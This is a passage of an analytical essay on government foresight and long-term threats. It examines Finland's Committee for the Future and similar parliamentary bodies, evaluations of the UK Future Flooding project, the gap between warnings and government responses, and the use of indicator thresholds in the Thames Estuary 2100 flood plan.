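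The Committee has a better argument about timing. The Commission formally asked for its opinion on 14 January 2026, four months after publishing the report. The deadline for public comments on the next report passed eight days later, long before the Committee adopted its opinion. Von Brockdorff wants consultation at several stages of the work instead of only at the end.

In its reply, the European Commission (2026) repeated that, from 2026, scenarios would inform its reports, but it did not commit to publishing stress tests of its recommendations. It answered the request for a permanent role by listing the consultations it already holds. It agreed that the institutions should cooperate closely on foresight and named ESPAS as the framework for this.

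The Committee had also asked for common measures of social, economic and institutional resilience. The Commission offered its work on measuring well-being and a planned index of fairness between generations. Both overlap with resilience but differ from it, since people can be prosperous and satisfied in a country that depends on a single supplier for its medicines. The Commission said only that it "takes note" of six further recommendations, including one for separate chapters on how climate change, biodiversity loss and pollution might develop over the short, medium and long term.

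## Parliamentary committees for the future

Finland's parliament requires the government to report on the long-term future once in every four-year term, whereas the European Commission was free to skip its foresight report in 2024. The Committee for the Future, a standing committee of 17 MPs, writes parliament's formal reply. It dates from 1993 and was the first of its kind. Such committees examine long-term questions and normally handle no bills, so their members have time for slow threats that other committees put off, but they have few means of making anyone act.

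### How Finland got its committee

Two former academics, the Green MP Eero Paloheimo and the conservative Martti Tiuri, did most to bring the committee about. Arter (2000), in *The Model for Parliaments in the Future*, describes how Paloheimo spent five years canvassing colleagues. By 1992, 167 of the 200 MPs had signed in support of a constitutional amendment requiring every new government to present its long-term plans. It probably helped that Finland was in its worst-ever recession and had just applied to join the EU.

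Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee opposed the amendment, partly because requiring a government to report on plans beyond its own term would be unusual. MPs settled for a resolution, which had less force, and in 1993 they created a temporary committee to respond to the first report. Many MPs thought the committee unnecessary, since existing committees could look ahead themselves. One experienced MP warned a newcomer against joining what he called "a bit of a hoo-ha committee". MPs made the committee permanent only in December 1999, in a free vote of 96 to 73, although the Constitutional Law Committee had advised against this by 13 to 4.

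### From the government's report to parliament's resolutions

The prime minister and cabinet choose each report's theme. Past themes include an ageing population (2004), a carbon-neutral future (2009) and the future of work (2017 and 2018). These would all be hard to score over the five-year window of a risk register. *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) explains that the report usually reaches parliament around the middle of the term. It cannot lead to a vote of confidence, so a government can discuss awkward long-term problems without risking its survival.

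By then the committee has usually learned from the Prime Minister's Office what the report will contain, and has started its own research. It hears dozens of experts, and calls more academics and fewer interest groups than other committees do. Its reply is about as long as the report. If members think the government has defined the subject too narrowly, they add topics of their own.

The reply can include resolutions, which become instructions to the government once the full parliament approves them. The government must then say in its annual reports what it has done about them. According to Koskimaa and Raunio, a resolution stays in force until the committee ends it, even after an election. This is probably the most useful part of the procedure for slow threats, because a new government inherits the question and the duty to report on it.

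The resolutions are binding, according to *Proactive parliaments* (2025), a case study from the Inter-Parliamentary Union. But a government can comply with a vague resolution without changing much. In 2023 parliament called for more youth participation, for schools to teach pupils how to think about the future, and for green transitions using new technologies. It would be hard to say when a government had done enough on any of these. Many resolutions also concern several ministries, so no single minister has to answer for them.

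Another problem is that the committee usually submits its reply at the very end of the term, when parliament has little time to debate a long document. The government that wrote the report is about to face an election, and the next government has to answer resolutions on a theme it did not choose. The reply may still influence what that government decides to study.

Sanna Marin's government left even less time, adopting its report on 19 January 2023, less than three months before the election. The report, on the Finland of future generations, was more than 350 pages long and contained four scenarios (Heinonen, 2023, *Finnish National Foresight Process and Practices for Evidence-Based Decision Making*).

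### The committee's own projects and its limits

Finland's Committee for the Future works mostly on projects its members choose. They usually spend more than six months hearing experts and discussing priorities before settling the programme for the term. Between 2000 and 2018 the committee produced 76 publications, on subjects from nanotechnology to local democracy. The Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page lists more recent work, including a 2025 study of humanoid robots up to the 2040s. With four staff and about €70,000 a year for research, the committee relies heavily on outside experts, who write many of the longer reports.

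Few other MPs read these reports. Officials and MPs told Koskimaa and Raunio that colleagues lacked the time and found it hard to connect the reports to anything else parliament was doing. The reports may have more readers in the ministries, where officials prepare most policy.

The committee does not scrutinise ordinary bills or the budget. It can send a statement to another committee that asks for one, but it issued only 82 from 2000 to 2018. That is about four a year, compared with an average of nearly 20 for all committees between 2009 and 2017. Only one of the 82 concerned legislation. So if a slow threat calls for a new tax or a change in the law, other MPs will examine the bill.

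Members have mostly preferred not to work regularly on bills, fearing that it would bring in the party discipline that governs other committees. They value meetings that resemble an academic seminar. They have not always agreed easily, though. Arter reports that members held almost 200 votes on their first reply, and tossed a coin to decide one on whether aid should depend on family planning and other conditions. They avoided taking a position on new nuclear power stations, one of the most important long-term decisions Finland faced.

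### Similar bodies in other parliaments

The widest comparison of such bodies is Koskimaa and Raunio's *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (2023). They surveyed all 192 national legislatures in spring 2020, but only 16% replied. They then searched every parliament's website and interviewed ten officials and MPs who knew the bodies well. They found eight committees and two research centres still operating, and three bodies that no longer existed. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) adds a committee that Paraguay's Senate set up in late 2023.

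| Parliament | Body | Since | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Committee | 1993 | Replies to the government's report; own projects |
| Chile (Senate) | Committee | 2012 | Science and technology, including some bills |
| Brazil (Senate) | Committee | 2013 | Public hearings and reports |
| Austria (upper house) | Committee | 2015 | Reports, mostly on technology and innovation |
| Estonia | Research centre | 2017 | Scenarios, with MPs in steering groups |
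| South Korea | Research institute | 2018 | Long-term research and national strategy |
| Iceland | Committee | 2018; in parliament since 2021 | Opinions and seminars; no bills or budgets |
| Philippines (Senate) | Committee | 2019 | Sustainable development and foresight |
| Lithuania | Committee | 2020 | National strategy; can propose legislation |
| Uruguay | Committee | 2021 | Yearly report on the future to both chambers |
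| Paraguay (Senate) | Advisory committee | 2023 | Opinions on science and technology bills |

Most of these committees have limited powers, but some are less detached from lawmaking than Finland's. In its 2023–2024 session, Paraguay's committee received 28 bills and government policies and gave opinions on nine of them. In Lithuania, ministries must report how they have responded to the committee's recommendations.

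The IPU credits several of these committees with influencing policy. In May 2022, for example, the Lithuanian committee adopted a resolution on energy independence, and the energy ministry responded with a plan to make public buildings more efficient by 2030. But Russia had invaded Ukraine three months before the resolution, so the ministry already had good reason to save energy. Chile's committee has a stronger claim to influence, because it helped pass the 2018 law that created a science ministry and ensured that the law included a council to propose long-term national strategies.

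### Influence and survival

Koskimaa and Raunio argue that a parliamentary body for the future is unlikely to be both influential and long-lived. Its existence depends on MPs, and a body that can delay or change laws competes with ministers, party leaders and established committees. MPs have little reason to close a weak body, which threatens none of these groups and may even benefit them, as the Finnish committee does by giving parliament a good reputation abroad.

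This rivalry can begin before a committee for the future exists. Germany's parliament twice considered and rejected a full committee because existing committees feared a "supercommittee" that could overrule them. In South Korea, two successive Speakers wanted a committee, but MPs and the finance ministry resisted, and the country created a research institute instead.

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created the post of commissioner for future generations. The commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, could comment on every subject except defence and foreign policy. He could also attend committee meetings, recommend laws and delay bills that neglected future generations. Senior MPs objected to these powers and to how actively he used them. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him, and the Knesset formally abolished the post in 2010.

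Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 to protect the right to a healthy environment. The ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, could investigate complaints, comment on bills and in some cases delay decisions. His interventions divided MPs, particularly when they had economic costs. In 2012 parliament merged the office into that of a general commissioner for fundamental rights. The ombudsman's post survives, but with much weaker powers.

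Argentina's Senate set up a purely advisory commission in mid-2019 to study the future of work over the next 10 to 20 years. The commission held some meetings but never published its report. It ended that December, when the government changed.

### How far the cases support the trade-off

On a simple count, the argument looks strong. The 2023 study covers 13 bodies, of which three ended, including both of those with strong powers. If power had nothing to do with survival, the chance that both strong bodies would be among the three that ended is

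$$\frac{3}{13} \times \frac{2}{12} \approx 3.8\%$$

This figure depends on having found all the weak bodies that ended, which are the hardest to find because a commission that met a few times and disappeared may leave nothing on a parliament's website. Koskimaa and Raunio came across a discontinued Mexican commission from 2004 but could learn nothing more about it. If they had missed five such bodies, the total would be 18, of which eight had ended, and the chance would rise to about 18%.

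The two strong bodies were also single officials, while the others were committees or research centres. One person who criticises a bill is an easier target than a committee on which every major party has seats, and Koskimaa and Raunio acknowledge that a lone commissioner is bound to divide opinion in a parliament. A committee with power to delay bills would be a better test, but none of the 13 cases was one.

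Changes in political support can explain the same endings. Israel's commissioner lost his main sponsor in 2006, the year his term ended, when the party leader Tommy Lapid retired. Hungary's ombudsman lost much of his support after the Fidesz party won a landslide in 2010. Argentina's commission had hardly any power and still ended with the government under which it began. In the mid-1990s a new majority in the US Congress cited cost and supposed political bias when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which could only advise.

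Chile's committee also counts against the argument, since it has worked on legislation and has lasted since 2012. Lithuania's committee has more formal power than Finland's and was still active in early 2025, but it is too new to be strong evidence. By then it had existed for about as long as Israel's commissioner lasted.

Koskimaa and Raunio partly allow for such cases by saying that the Israeli and Hungarian bodies were too strong *relative to their support*. This is more plausible than a simple trade-off between power and survival but harder to test, because once a body has closed, it is easy to conclude that it had too little support. The cases still give a parliament good reason to secure the backing of several parties before creating a body that can delay laws. Finland's committee had that backing from the start, but it also had weak powers, so its survival does not show which mattered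 more.

### Whether the Finnish committee has influenced decisions

The first evidence came from a questionnaire that Arter sent to all 17 members in January 2000, to which about 12 replied. Of those who answered the question, 73% thought the committee had been reasonably or very successful in bringing a long-term perspective to parliament's decisions, though they had an obvious interest in judging their own work a success. Half of the respondents thought other MPs saw the committee as low in status. A senior parliamentary official praised its reports but saw no direct effect on everyday legislation.

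Two decades later, Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, drew on 18 interviews with committee members, parliamentary staff and senior officials. They looked for ways in which such a committee could matter and found three:

- It brings more people into foresight, including opposition MPs, researchers and charities, and keeps the work going when governments change.
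- It makes the government explain its foresight in public and answer parliament's criticisms.
- It involves ordinary citizens, as when it used an online platform in 2013 to collect ideas for a law on off-road traffic.

An interviewee contrasted the first of these with Sweden, where incoming governments have usually stopped their predecessors' foresight projects. There is a fairly clear example of the second. In its reply to Juha Sipilä's government, the committee asked for ministries to play a larger part in preparing the report on the future. Heinonen notes that officials from all the ministries then prepared the first part of the 2023 report together for the first time. This changed how Finland does foresight, but not its policy on any slow threat.

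Koskimaa and Raunio call the committee's direct effects on policy "selective at best" and find them hard to separate from those of the wider foresight network. Most of their interviewees worked with the committee or close to it, and may have overestimated its influence.

The most promising indirect evidence comes from former members who rose to high office. In 2020, Koskimaa and Raunio counted four former members among the six prime ministers appointed since 2000. Their later article names two of them, Sipilä (a member from 2011 to 2014) and Jyrki Katainen (chair from 2003 to 2007). Both are said to have pursued themes from the committee when in office, but neither article identifies a decision that would otherwise have been different.

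Four out of six is more than we would expect by chance. The committee has seats for 17 of the 200 MPs, or 8.5%. If parties filled those seats at random each term, an MP who served three terms would have a 23% chance of sitting on the committee at least once, so one or two of six such MPs would be former members. But parties do not choose at random, and ambitious MPs with wide interests may be more likely to ask for a seat.

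Katainen was one of them. In his first year in parliament, he told Arter that he had actively wanted the committee's "intellectual, value-oriented work". He later said that two terms there had left "a powerful mark" on him, and there is no reason to doubt it, though he was speaking at the committee's 25th anniversary. The committee probably strengthened an interest he already had.

Such a body may reach few MPs, as Estonia's Foresight Centre shows. About a third of the country's 101 MPs (roughly 34) take part in the centre's work, through steering groups that meet four or five times a year. According to Koskimaa and Raunio, only around 10% (about 10 MPs) are actively interested in what it does. If foresight works mainly through what MPs learn and take to other committees, the number who are interested matters more than the number who take part.

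### What evaluators of Finnish foresight found

The broadest evaluation covers the whole national foresight system, of which the committee is one part. For *Kansallinen ennakointi Suomessa 2020*, Pouru, Minkkinen and colleagues (2020) surveyed organisations involved in foresight, received 78 replies (a 44% response rate), conducted 15 interviews and held three workshops. They found that there was plenty of good information about the future, but that it was weakly linked to decisions. Of the respondents, 92% thought it important or very important to bring foresight into political decision-making more effectively.

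That percentage is less damning than it seems, because people who produce foresight will nearly always want politicians to use it more. A comparison with the government's earlier plans is more informative. A reform proposed in 2014 was meant to bring foresight organisations together and give their work a stronger role in decisions. Pouru and colleagues concluded that the first aim had gone fairly well but the second had not been achieved, at least in the form proposed. Some of the evaluators worked at the University of Turku's futures research centre, which also advises the committee, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh.

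The National Audit Office of Finland (NAOF) found much the same two years later. Its *Monitoring of the operating environment* (2022) reported that foresight information was abundant but fragmented, and that responsibility for producing it was unclear. NAOF recommended starting from what decision-makers need and giving them foresight on the questions they are about to decide, in time to use it. Demos Helsinki's *Kohti pitkajanteista hallintoa* (2024) still described an "impact gap" between knowledge about the future and its use in decisions.

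Finland has one of the world's most admired foresight systems and a committee that has lasted more than thirty years, yet the people who know the system best still think it has too little effect. Influence is generally hard to trace, which may hide some successes, but this does not explain why organisations inside the system, which would be the first to hear of them, are so dissatisfied.

Pouru and colleagues wanted to bring foresight closer to ministers. They proposed a council of state secretaries, who are ministers' senior political aides, to assess the long-term effects of major policies. They also wanted the cabinet to hold four sessions a year on a few long-term problems, returning to each about once a year. This would suit slow threats well, since ministers would have to check again whether each problem had grown.

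Koskimaa and Raunio suggest that a committee for the future could routinely comment on the long-term effects of government bills. This would give the committee a part in actual decisions, but could also subject its members to the party discipline they have tried to avoid. Alternatively, parliament could require the government to assess long-term effects in every bill, with or without a special committee, but MPs might then concentrate on the short-term effects and skip the long-term ones.

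## Whether foresight has changed decisions, and why warnings go unheeded

Finland's foresight system is widely admired but has few proven effects on policy, and evaluators elsewhere have had similar trouble finding effects. To show that foresight changed a decision, an evaluator has to name the decision, show that the foresight came first, and give a reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. The last step is the hardest, because nobody can observe how a spending review would have turned out if ministers hadn't read the foresight report.

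### Why most evaluations fall short

Most evaluators ask the people who produced or used the foresight whether it made a difference. *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) reviewed eight projects by the UK government's Foresight unit, which had commissioned the review. It drew on 50 interviews, an online survey of professionals, and searches of websites and newspapers for references to the projects. One researcher told the reviewers that the Department for Transport had used a project's scenarios in its business planning, but they could find nobody at the department to confirm it.

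Evaluators can also overstate foresight's influence by choosing only well-known successes. Dunleavy and colleagues found consistent, major effects for just two of the eight projects, those on flooding and obesity, and only the flood project had a discernible effect on Treasury decisions.

Successful prevention leaves little evidence behind, as with the Arctic fishing ban. Changes to flood defences could also take decades, so Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues (2013), in *From flood science to flood policy*, looked for awareness of the flood project and mentions of it in policy documents. Mentions are weak evidence, though. One respondent said people quoted the project more for its "authority" than as a basis for developing policy.

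A simple test would be to ask officials to record their preferred option before and after they see the foresight findings. This would show whether the findings had changed anyone's mind, without relying on memories several years later, but it would not prove that the final decision changed.

### The Future Flooding project

The best-documented claim that foresight changed a major decision concerns the flood project. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, started it in 2002, and its report came out in April 2004. About 45 senior scientists judged what would drive flood risk over the next 30 to 100 years. A computer model then produced national maps and damage estimates under four scenarios.

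In every scenario, flood losses grew if policy stayed the same. By the 2080s, the increase ranged from under £1 billion to about £27 billion a year. Keeping the risk at its existing level would require spending an average of £1 billion to £2 billion a year on rivers and coasts over the next 50 years.

The Government Office for Science's *Mid-term Review* (2011) credits the project with contributing to a one-third rise in government spending on flood and coastal erosion, from £600 million in 2007–08 to £800 million in 2010–11. It says the Treasury "directly attributed" the increase to the project, but in the passage it quotes, the Treasury says only that spending would rise "in line with" findings about the growing danger. The passage also says the project "both highlighted" this danger, which implies that the Treasury had named a second report that the quotation leaves out.

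Even the date of the decision is unclear. The Government Office for Science places it in the 2007 spending review, but Dunleavy and colleagues say that the Treasury agreed to the extra £200 million in 2005. The difference matters because England's severe floods in the summer of 2007 could have influenced a decision made that autumn, but not one made in 2005.

The government had other reasons to spend more. Floods in 2000 had alarmed the public and politicians, and officials were already moving from building defences to managing flood risk more broadly. When the report came out, the environment minister, Elliot Morley, said that spending had risen significantly over the previous three years, according to 4NI's *Flooding costs set to rise up to 20 fold*. To credit the report with higher spending, an evaluator would have to show that spending rose faster after it than before.

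The best evidence that the project made a difference comes from people who worked on flood policy. John Harman, who chaired the Environment Agency at the time, said that without the project, changes already under way inside the agency would have taken much longer to affect practice. He thought the government would probably have rejected some of them outright, such as coastal realignment, which means moving defences inland and letting the sea take some land. An official at Defra, the environment department, said that in their personal view the project had "undoubtedly" led to more funding.

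Other officials were more guarded. One told Dunleavy and colleagues that foresight had been "30 to 40 per cent significant" for the government's 2005 flood strategy. Another said the department would have "eventually got round to" the work anyway. Doing it sooner can still be valuable. If the project brought forward £200 million a year of extra spending by two years, it added £400 million of flood protection, even if policy later ended up the same.

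Harman's statement and the Defra official's come from a survey for which Oxford researchers sent 23 letters and received 15 replies. The Government Office for Science and Penning-Rowsell and colleagues both used this survey, so their reviews do not independently confirm each other. Two of the reviewers had been lead experts on the project, but the Oxford researchers had no part in it.

The project therefore meets the first two parts of the standard and partly meets the third. Penning-Rowsell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion despite their connection to the project. They write that it "did not create policy change but facilitated its legitimation", meaning it gave officials good arguments for a course they already favoured.

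Flooding was also an easier subject in some ways than most slow threats, because the project had many supporters and few opponents. Almost every British flood researcher took part, so few were left to dispute the results. Engineers and researchers welcomed a finding that implied bigger budgets, and the project did not threaten any powerful group. The team also worked to persuade the Treasury that the costs were manageable. One person told Dunleavy and colleagues that the presentation of the results was deliberately confusing "in order not to alarm Treasury".

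### Reviews of several countries

Comparisons between countries mostly examine how governments organise foresight. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) covers Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. It draws on published literature, interviews, and a workshop with more than 30 experienced practitioners. Policymakers told the researchers they valued foresight, but the researchers found it difficult to trace specific policy changes to specific foresight projects.

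The reviewers chose the eight countries partly because their foresight seemed influential, so the sample cannot show how often foresight fails. The School of International Futures also provides foresight services, so it has some interest in a favourable result. Even so, it concludes that in most governments, including those that have long practised foresight, it has less effect than it could.

It cites Singapore's quick recovery from the global financial crisis as a sign of what foresight can do. But it does not name a decision that foresight changed, and Singapore differs in many other ways from countries that recovered more slowly. It also mentions research that links companies' foresight to their later growth, though well-managed companies may be better at both.

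The OECD's *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (2022) collects examples to illustrate "successful foresight institutionalisation", or making foresight a regular part of government. The examples are useful to a government setting up a foresight unit, but they do not test whether such units improve decisions. Heo and Seo (2021) observe that governments around the world have organised and reported foresight work in similar ways. This makes it harder to learn from comparisons, because few approaches differ.

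More recent work also leaves open whether foresight changed decisions. In its 2025 case studies, the Inter-Parliamentary Union credits several committees for the future with influencing policy, but does not establish what would have happened without them. Anghel's count of EU impact assessments shows how often officials used foresight, but not whether it changed their choices.

### When experts already know about the threat

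Foresight may also address the wrong problem. Boin and colleagues begin their 2021 book by asking why governments do not prioritise threats that "so many experts" already regard as large-scale crises. Their case studies include antimicrobial resistance, cyber attacks, mass data collection, migration, Covid-19 and the Groningen earthquakes. In each, some experts had recognised the danger well before governments responded adequately. Better scanning would have told ministers little that their advisers could not already tell them. Governments mostly lacked attention to the threat and the will to act on it.

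One reason warnings go unheeded is that authorities often deal with each incident separately. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Technicians could restore the computers and declare the incident over while organisations went on running other systems without the latest fixes. The book treats WannaCry as part of a creeping crisis because the attack was only one result of a weakness that remained.

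How people frame a problem also affects who feels responsible for it. Migrants reached Europe's borders in growing numbers for years before governments recognised a crisis for the whole continent. Until then, most countries could regard the arrivals as a matter for the countries on the border. A flattering description can also hide a threat. Boin and colleagues note that the American financial crisis developed behind success stories about a booming economy.

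It is harder to overcome dependence on whatever causes the harm, such as gas revenue, cheap antibiotics or online services provided in exchange for personal data. More information may change nothing in these cases, because the people who would have to act already know about the danger and still want the benefits.

The last cause is the failure of imagination already seen with Covid-19. Ekengren adds more practical obstacles: governments have little experience of such threats, the organisations responsible keep changing, and national and local authorities are often unsure which of them should act.

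Foresight could help with some of these causes. Horizon scanners can connect separate incidents, and scenarios can help people imagine the consequences or see a problem differently. It is much less clear how scanning or scenarios would reduce a government's dependence on gas revenue.

The case studies show that knowing about a threat is often not enough. They do not show that detection is rarely the problem, because such a collection can only include threats that somebody has noticed. A general commitment to prevention is often not enough either. *Why isn't government policy more preventive?* (Cairney and St Denny, 2020) describes a large gap between what UK governments have achieved and their decades-old slogan that "prevention is better than cure".

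### Hindsight and ignored warnings

The warning-response gap is the failure of a correct warning to produce timely action. Much of the research on it concerns war and mass atrocities. George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997) gave an early account, and many later writers blamed leaders for lacking the political will to act. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* still lists limited political will among the main causes, along with institutional inertia and fragmented accountability.

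In *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*, Meyer, Otto and colleagues (2010) approached the gap between warning and response as a problem of persuasion. For their research project, they examined conflicts including those in Rwanda, Kosovo, Macedonia, Darfur and Georgia, interviewed officials from several governments and international organisations, and analysed reports by journalists and charities. According to Duck of Minerva's *Conflict prevention and early warnings* (2011), they found that valid warnings about Rwanda emerged only once the conflict was escalating.

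Leaders may have had fewer good warnings before crises than is commonly believed. People who know how a crisis ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. King's College London, describing a lecture Meyer gave in 2014, reports that judgements against leaders for ignoring warnings are often unsustainable for this reason. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) also want researchers to distinguish actual warnings from signs and indications. A report that mentions rising tension may look like a warning afterwards, even if its author never said that a massacre was likely.

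The earlier example of a scanning unit that flagged 57 issues, eight of which became serious, shows how this can happen. An inquiry into any of those eight would find a correct warning in the files and might well ask why the minister had ignored it. It would have no reason to look for the other 49 flags, which had arrived in the same year and looked much the same.

Hindsight bias makes past warnings look clearer than they were at the time. This is a better excuse for officials who missed a sudden war than for those who neglected a slow threat. In Groningen, officials could reasonably have doubted the first report of an unusual tremor in 1986, but doubt was much harder to justify by 2013, after twenty years of earthquakes and official studies.

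Governments can also react too strongly. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, recalls that critics accused the UK of overreacting to the 2009 swine flu, which proved much milder than expected. Many officials still remembered this when Covid-19 arrived. If governments took drastic action on every warning, they would waste money on harmless issues and have less for serious ones.

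### What makes a warning persuasive

Meyer's research suggests that who gives the warning matters a great deal. Effective warners tend to have the decision-maker's trust, a good record, a similar political outlook and some willingness to risk their careers. They also understand what the decision-maker cares about. One of the most successful warnings Meyer found covered both the suffering a conflict would cause and the votes that might be lost if it upset evangelical Christians.

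This advice is useful, but it also means that leaders may be least likely to listen to people who disagree with them, even though they may especially need those people's warnings. Meyer accepts that unreceptive leaders may still be the main reason warnings go unheeded, and wants leaders to make clear who is responsible for acting on a warning and to let officials dissent without harming their careers.

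A good warning also gives the decision-maker something to do. According to Meyer, a team at Imperial College London influenced the British response to Covid-19 partly because its model showed how deaths might rise or fall under different policies. *Anticipating crises and the policy failures they may represent* (2022), the announcement of a talk hosted by Norway's security authority (NSM), adds that warnings about slow threats should say when current policy looks likely to fail. Otherwise a minister can agree that the threat is serious but reply that the government already has a plan.

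The flood project did most of this. King had access to the prime minister, the estimates were in terms the Treasury understood, and the report showed how far losses could rise under existing policy and what other measures could achieve. The team also released its findings in stages so that officials would not be surprised. Officials already knew that flood risk was growing, so the project succeeded at least as much by persuading them as by discovering anything new.

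### Whether foresight can build attention

Supporters of foresight can therefore reply that, besides detecting threats, it can also make people care about the ones they already know. The flood project partly supports this. Nearly all the survey respondents who commented thought it had raised awareness of climate change, because it turned a general danger into maps and costs. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, was an exception and saw no significant effect among scientists.

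Public attention to the project faded quickly, and it mainly held the interest of people who already worked on flooding. Penning-Rowsell and colleagues found at least 28 references to it in national newspapers over about six years, with a marked drop after the launch. Some people told Dunleavy and colleagues that the project had achieved little at local level, where councils lacked the staff and money for flood work.

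Pandemics are stronger evidence against the reply. The School of International Futures notes that many foresight exercises had identified them before Covid-19, yet governments failed to act or "sustain attention". The UK had ranked an influenza pandemic among its gravest risks for over a decade.

Some warnings about slow threats do succeed. The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* cites the scientists who warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosols, were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out. But industry could develop substitutes, which made CFCs easier to give up than antibiotics or fossil fuels would be. The warning also came from researchers in the field rather than a government foresight unit.

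### Ekengren's eight strategies

Ekengren's February 2026 strategies focus more on attention than on detection. Ekengren does not test them, but several resemble what happened in the flood project two decades earlier.

| Strategy | Closest equivalent in the flood project |
|---|---|
| Put a price on inaction | Estimated extra losses of up to £27 billion a year |
| Set goals with dedicated budgets | A three-year rise in spending, but no lasting commitment |
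| Bring researchers into the civil-service team | Close cooperation, though the findings stayed independent |
| Support leaders and officials who champion the issue | David King, with support from Elliot Morley |
| Use the attention that follows a warning incident | The project began two years after the floods of 2000 |
| Keep the memory of past disasters alive | No clear equivalent |
| Learn from others who have had the crisis | Mostly the reverse, as China adapted the British method |
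| Make the risk real for citizens | Maps in the press, but little coverage after the launch |

The match is encouraging, but one success is not enough to tell which strategies mattered. King's support might have brought success without the cost estimates, or the floods of 2000 might have done so without either.

Some of the strategies also have drawbacks. Estimating the cost of inaction can persuade a finance ministry, but the European Environment Agency warns that such estimates have often been far too low. A low estimate could make delay look sensible. Bringing researchers into the civil-service team may help them be heard, but Defra and the Association of British Insurers both valued the flood project's independence from government.

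Ekengren also advises policymakers to tell the public that a creeping crisis is certain to explode and that only the timing is unknown. This may keep attention high after an incident, but some threats recede or never become acute. If officials present every slow threat as certain to explode, people will have good reason to doubt the next warning. Giving a range of likely outcomes would be less dramatic and easier to defend later.

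The larger weakness is that nobody has to act on a problem just because it is getting attention. By late 2010 the government was cutting flood funding, against the project's recommendations, and one respondent could not say whether the project had made the cuts any smaller. In their comment on Ekengren's article, officials proposed thresholds for early action, which would give governments a reason to respond even after public attention had moved elsewhere.

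## Tying slow indicators to decisions in advance

Flood engineers and bank regulators already use agreed thresholds for early action. They choose indicators, set the values that require action, allow for the time a response takes, name who must decide, and review the arrangement on fixed dates.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how to choose indicators for water management. Indicators that track the cause of a threat, such as sea level, tend to give earlier and clearer signals. Those that track whether defences still work, such as the cost of flood damage, react later but are more likely to convince the people in charge, who answer for the damage. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend using both kinds, and they want every indicator to be measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to an institution that can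 act on it.

### Working back from the date of need

The latest safe date for a decision follows from a simple subtraction:

$$\text{decision date} = \text{date of need} - \text{lead time}$$

If a sea defence takes 15 years to build and a city will need it in 2065, the city has to decide by 2050. If the sea rises faster and the city needs the defence by 2050, it has to decide by 2035. A lead time of 25 years would also bring the decision forward, to 2040 for a defence needed in 2065. Lead time includes studies, consultation, buying land and finding money as well as construction.

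Fixed review dates can bring the decision forward again. If it falls due in 2048 and officials meet in 2045 and 2050, they have to decide in 2045, because the 2050 review would be two years too late.

Officials can convert the date into a trigger on the indicator. Suppose a wall stops being high enough once the sea has risen by 40 cm, and raising it takes 15 years. At 3.6 mm a year, the sea rises 5.4 cm in that time, so the trigger should be 34.6 cm. If the rate later increases to 8 mm a year, the sea rises 12 cm in 15 years and the trigger should fall to 28 cm. Officials who kept the old trigger would have less than seven years to do work that takes 15. If a threat is speeding up, they need to review the trigger as well as the indicator.

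### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, first published its plan for the Thames Estuary in 2012. The defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten indicators:

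- sea level;
- extreme water levels;
- river flows;
- the condition of the defences;
- operation of the Thames Barrier;
- people, property, infrastructure and policy;
- erosion and deposition;
- habitat;
- social, cultural and commercial value;
- attitudes to flood risk.

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river at Woolwich in east London. Operators close it when they expect a tide high enough to overtop the walls upstream. As the sea rises they will have to close it more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes the gates less reliable. The Environment Agency has therefore limited closures to an average of 50 a year. Higher walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open for more tides, so the agency plans to raise the walls before closures reach the limit.

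Counting past closures would be a poor way to set that date. By 2021 the agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures per year, although the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by about 3.6 mm a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 mm since 1911. In most years operators closed the barrier five times or fewer. They closed it 50 times in 2013–14, but Carbon Brief reported that 38 of the first 43 closures that winter were to relieve river flooding, so a trigger based on a single year would have gone off because of heavy rain.

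The agency relies on projections instead. In 2021 and 2022 it worked with the University of Southampton on a model that simulates many possible futures, varying sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and the accuracy of forecasts. Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that the results led the agency to bring forward the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. The change reflected new climate data and the effect of peaks in the tidal cycle.

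The Environment Agency announced that change in April 2023 in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, along with an earlier date for deciding what to do about the barrier. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the later deadlines.

| Step | Original deadline | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream defences, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
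| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences, second stage | 2100 | 2090 |

The upstream deadline moved because London will need higher walls sooner. The barrier decision moved because the agency now allowed 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20, though it still expected to need the new or upgraded barrier in 2070.

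It also raised its estimate of the planning time for downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Planning for walls due in 2040 would have to start between 2025 and 2030, or earlier to allow for construction. The Environment Agency expects to agree with councils and owners on a plan for raising the defences by 2030, so little time is left.

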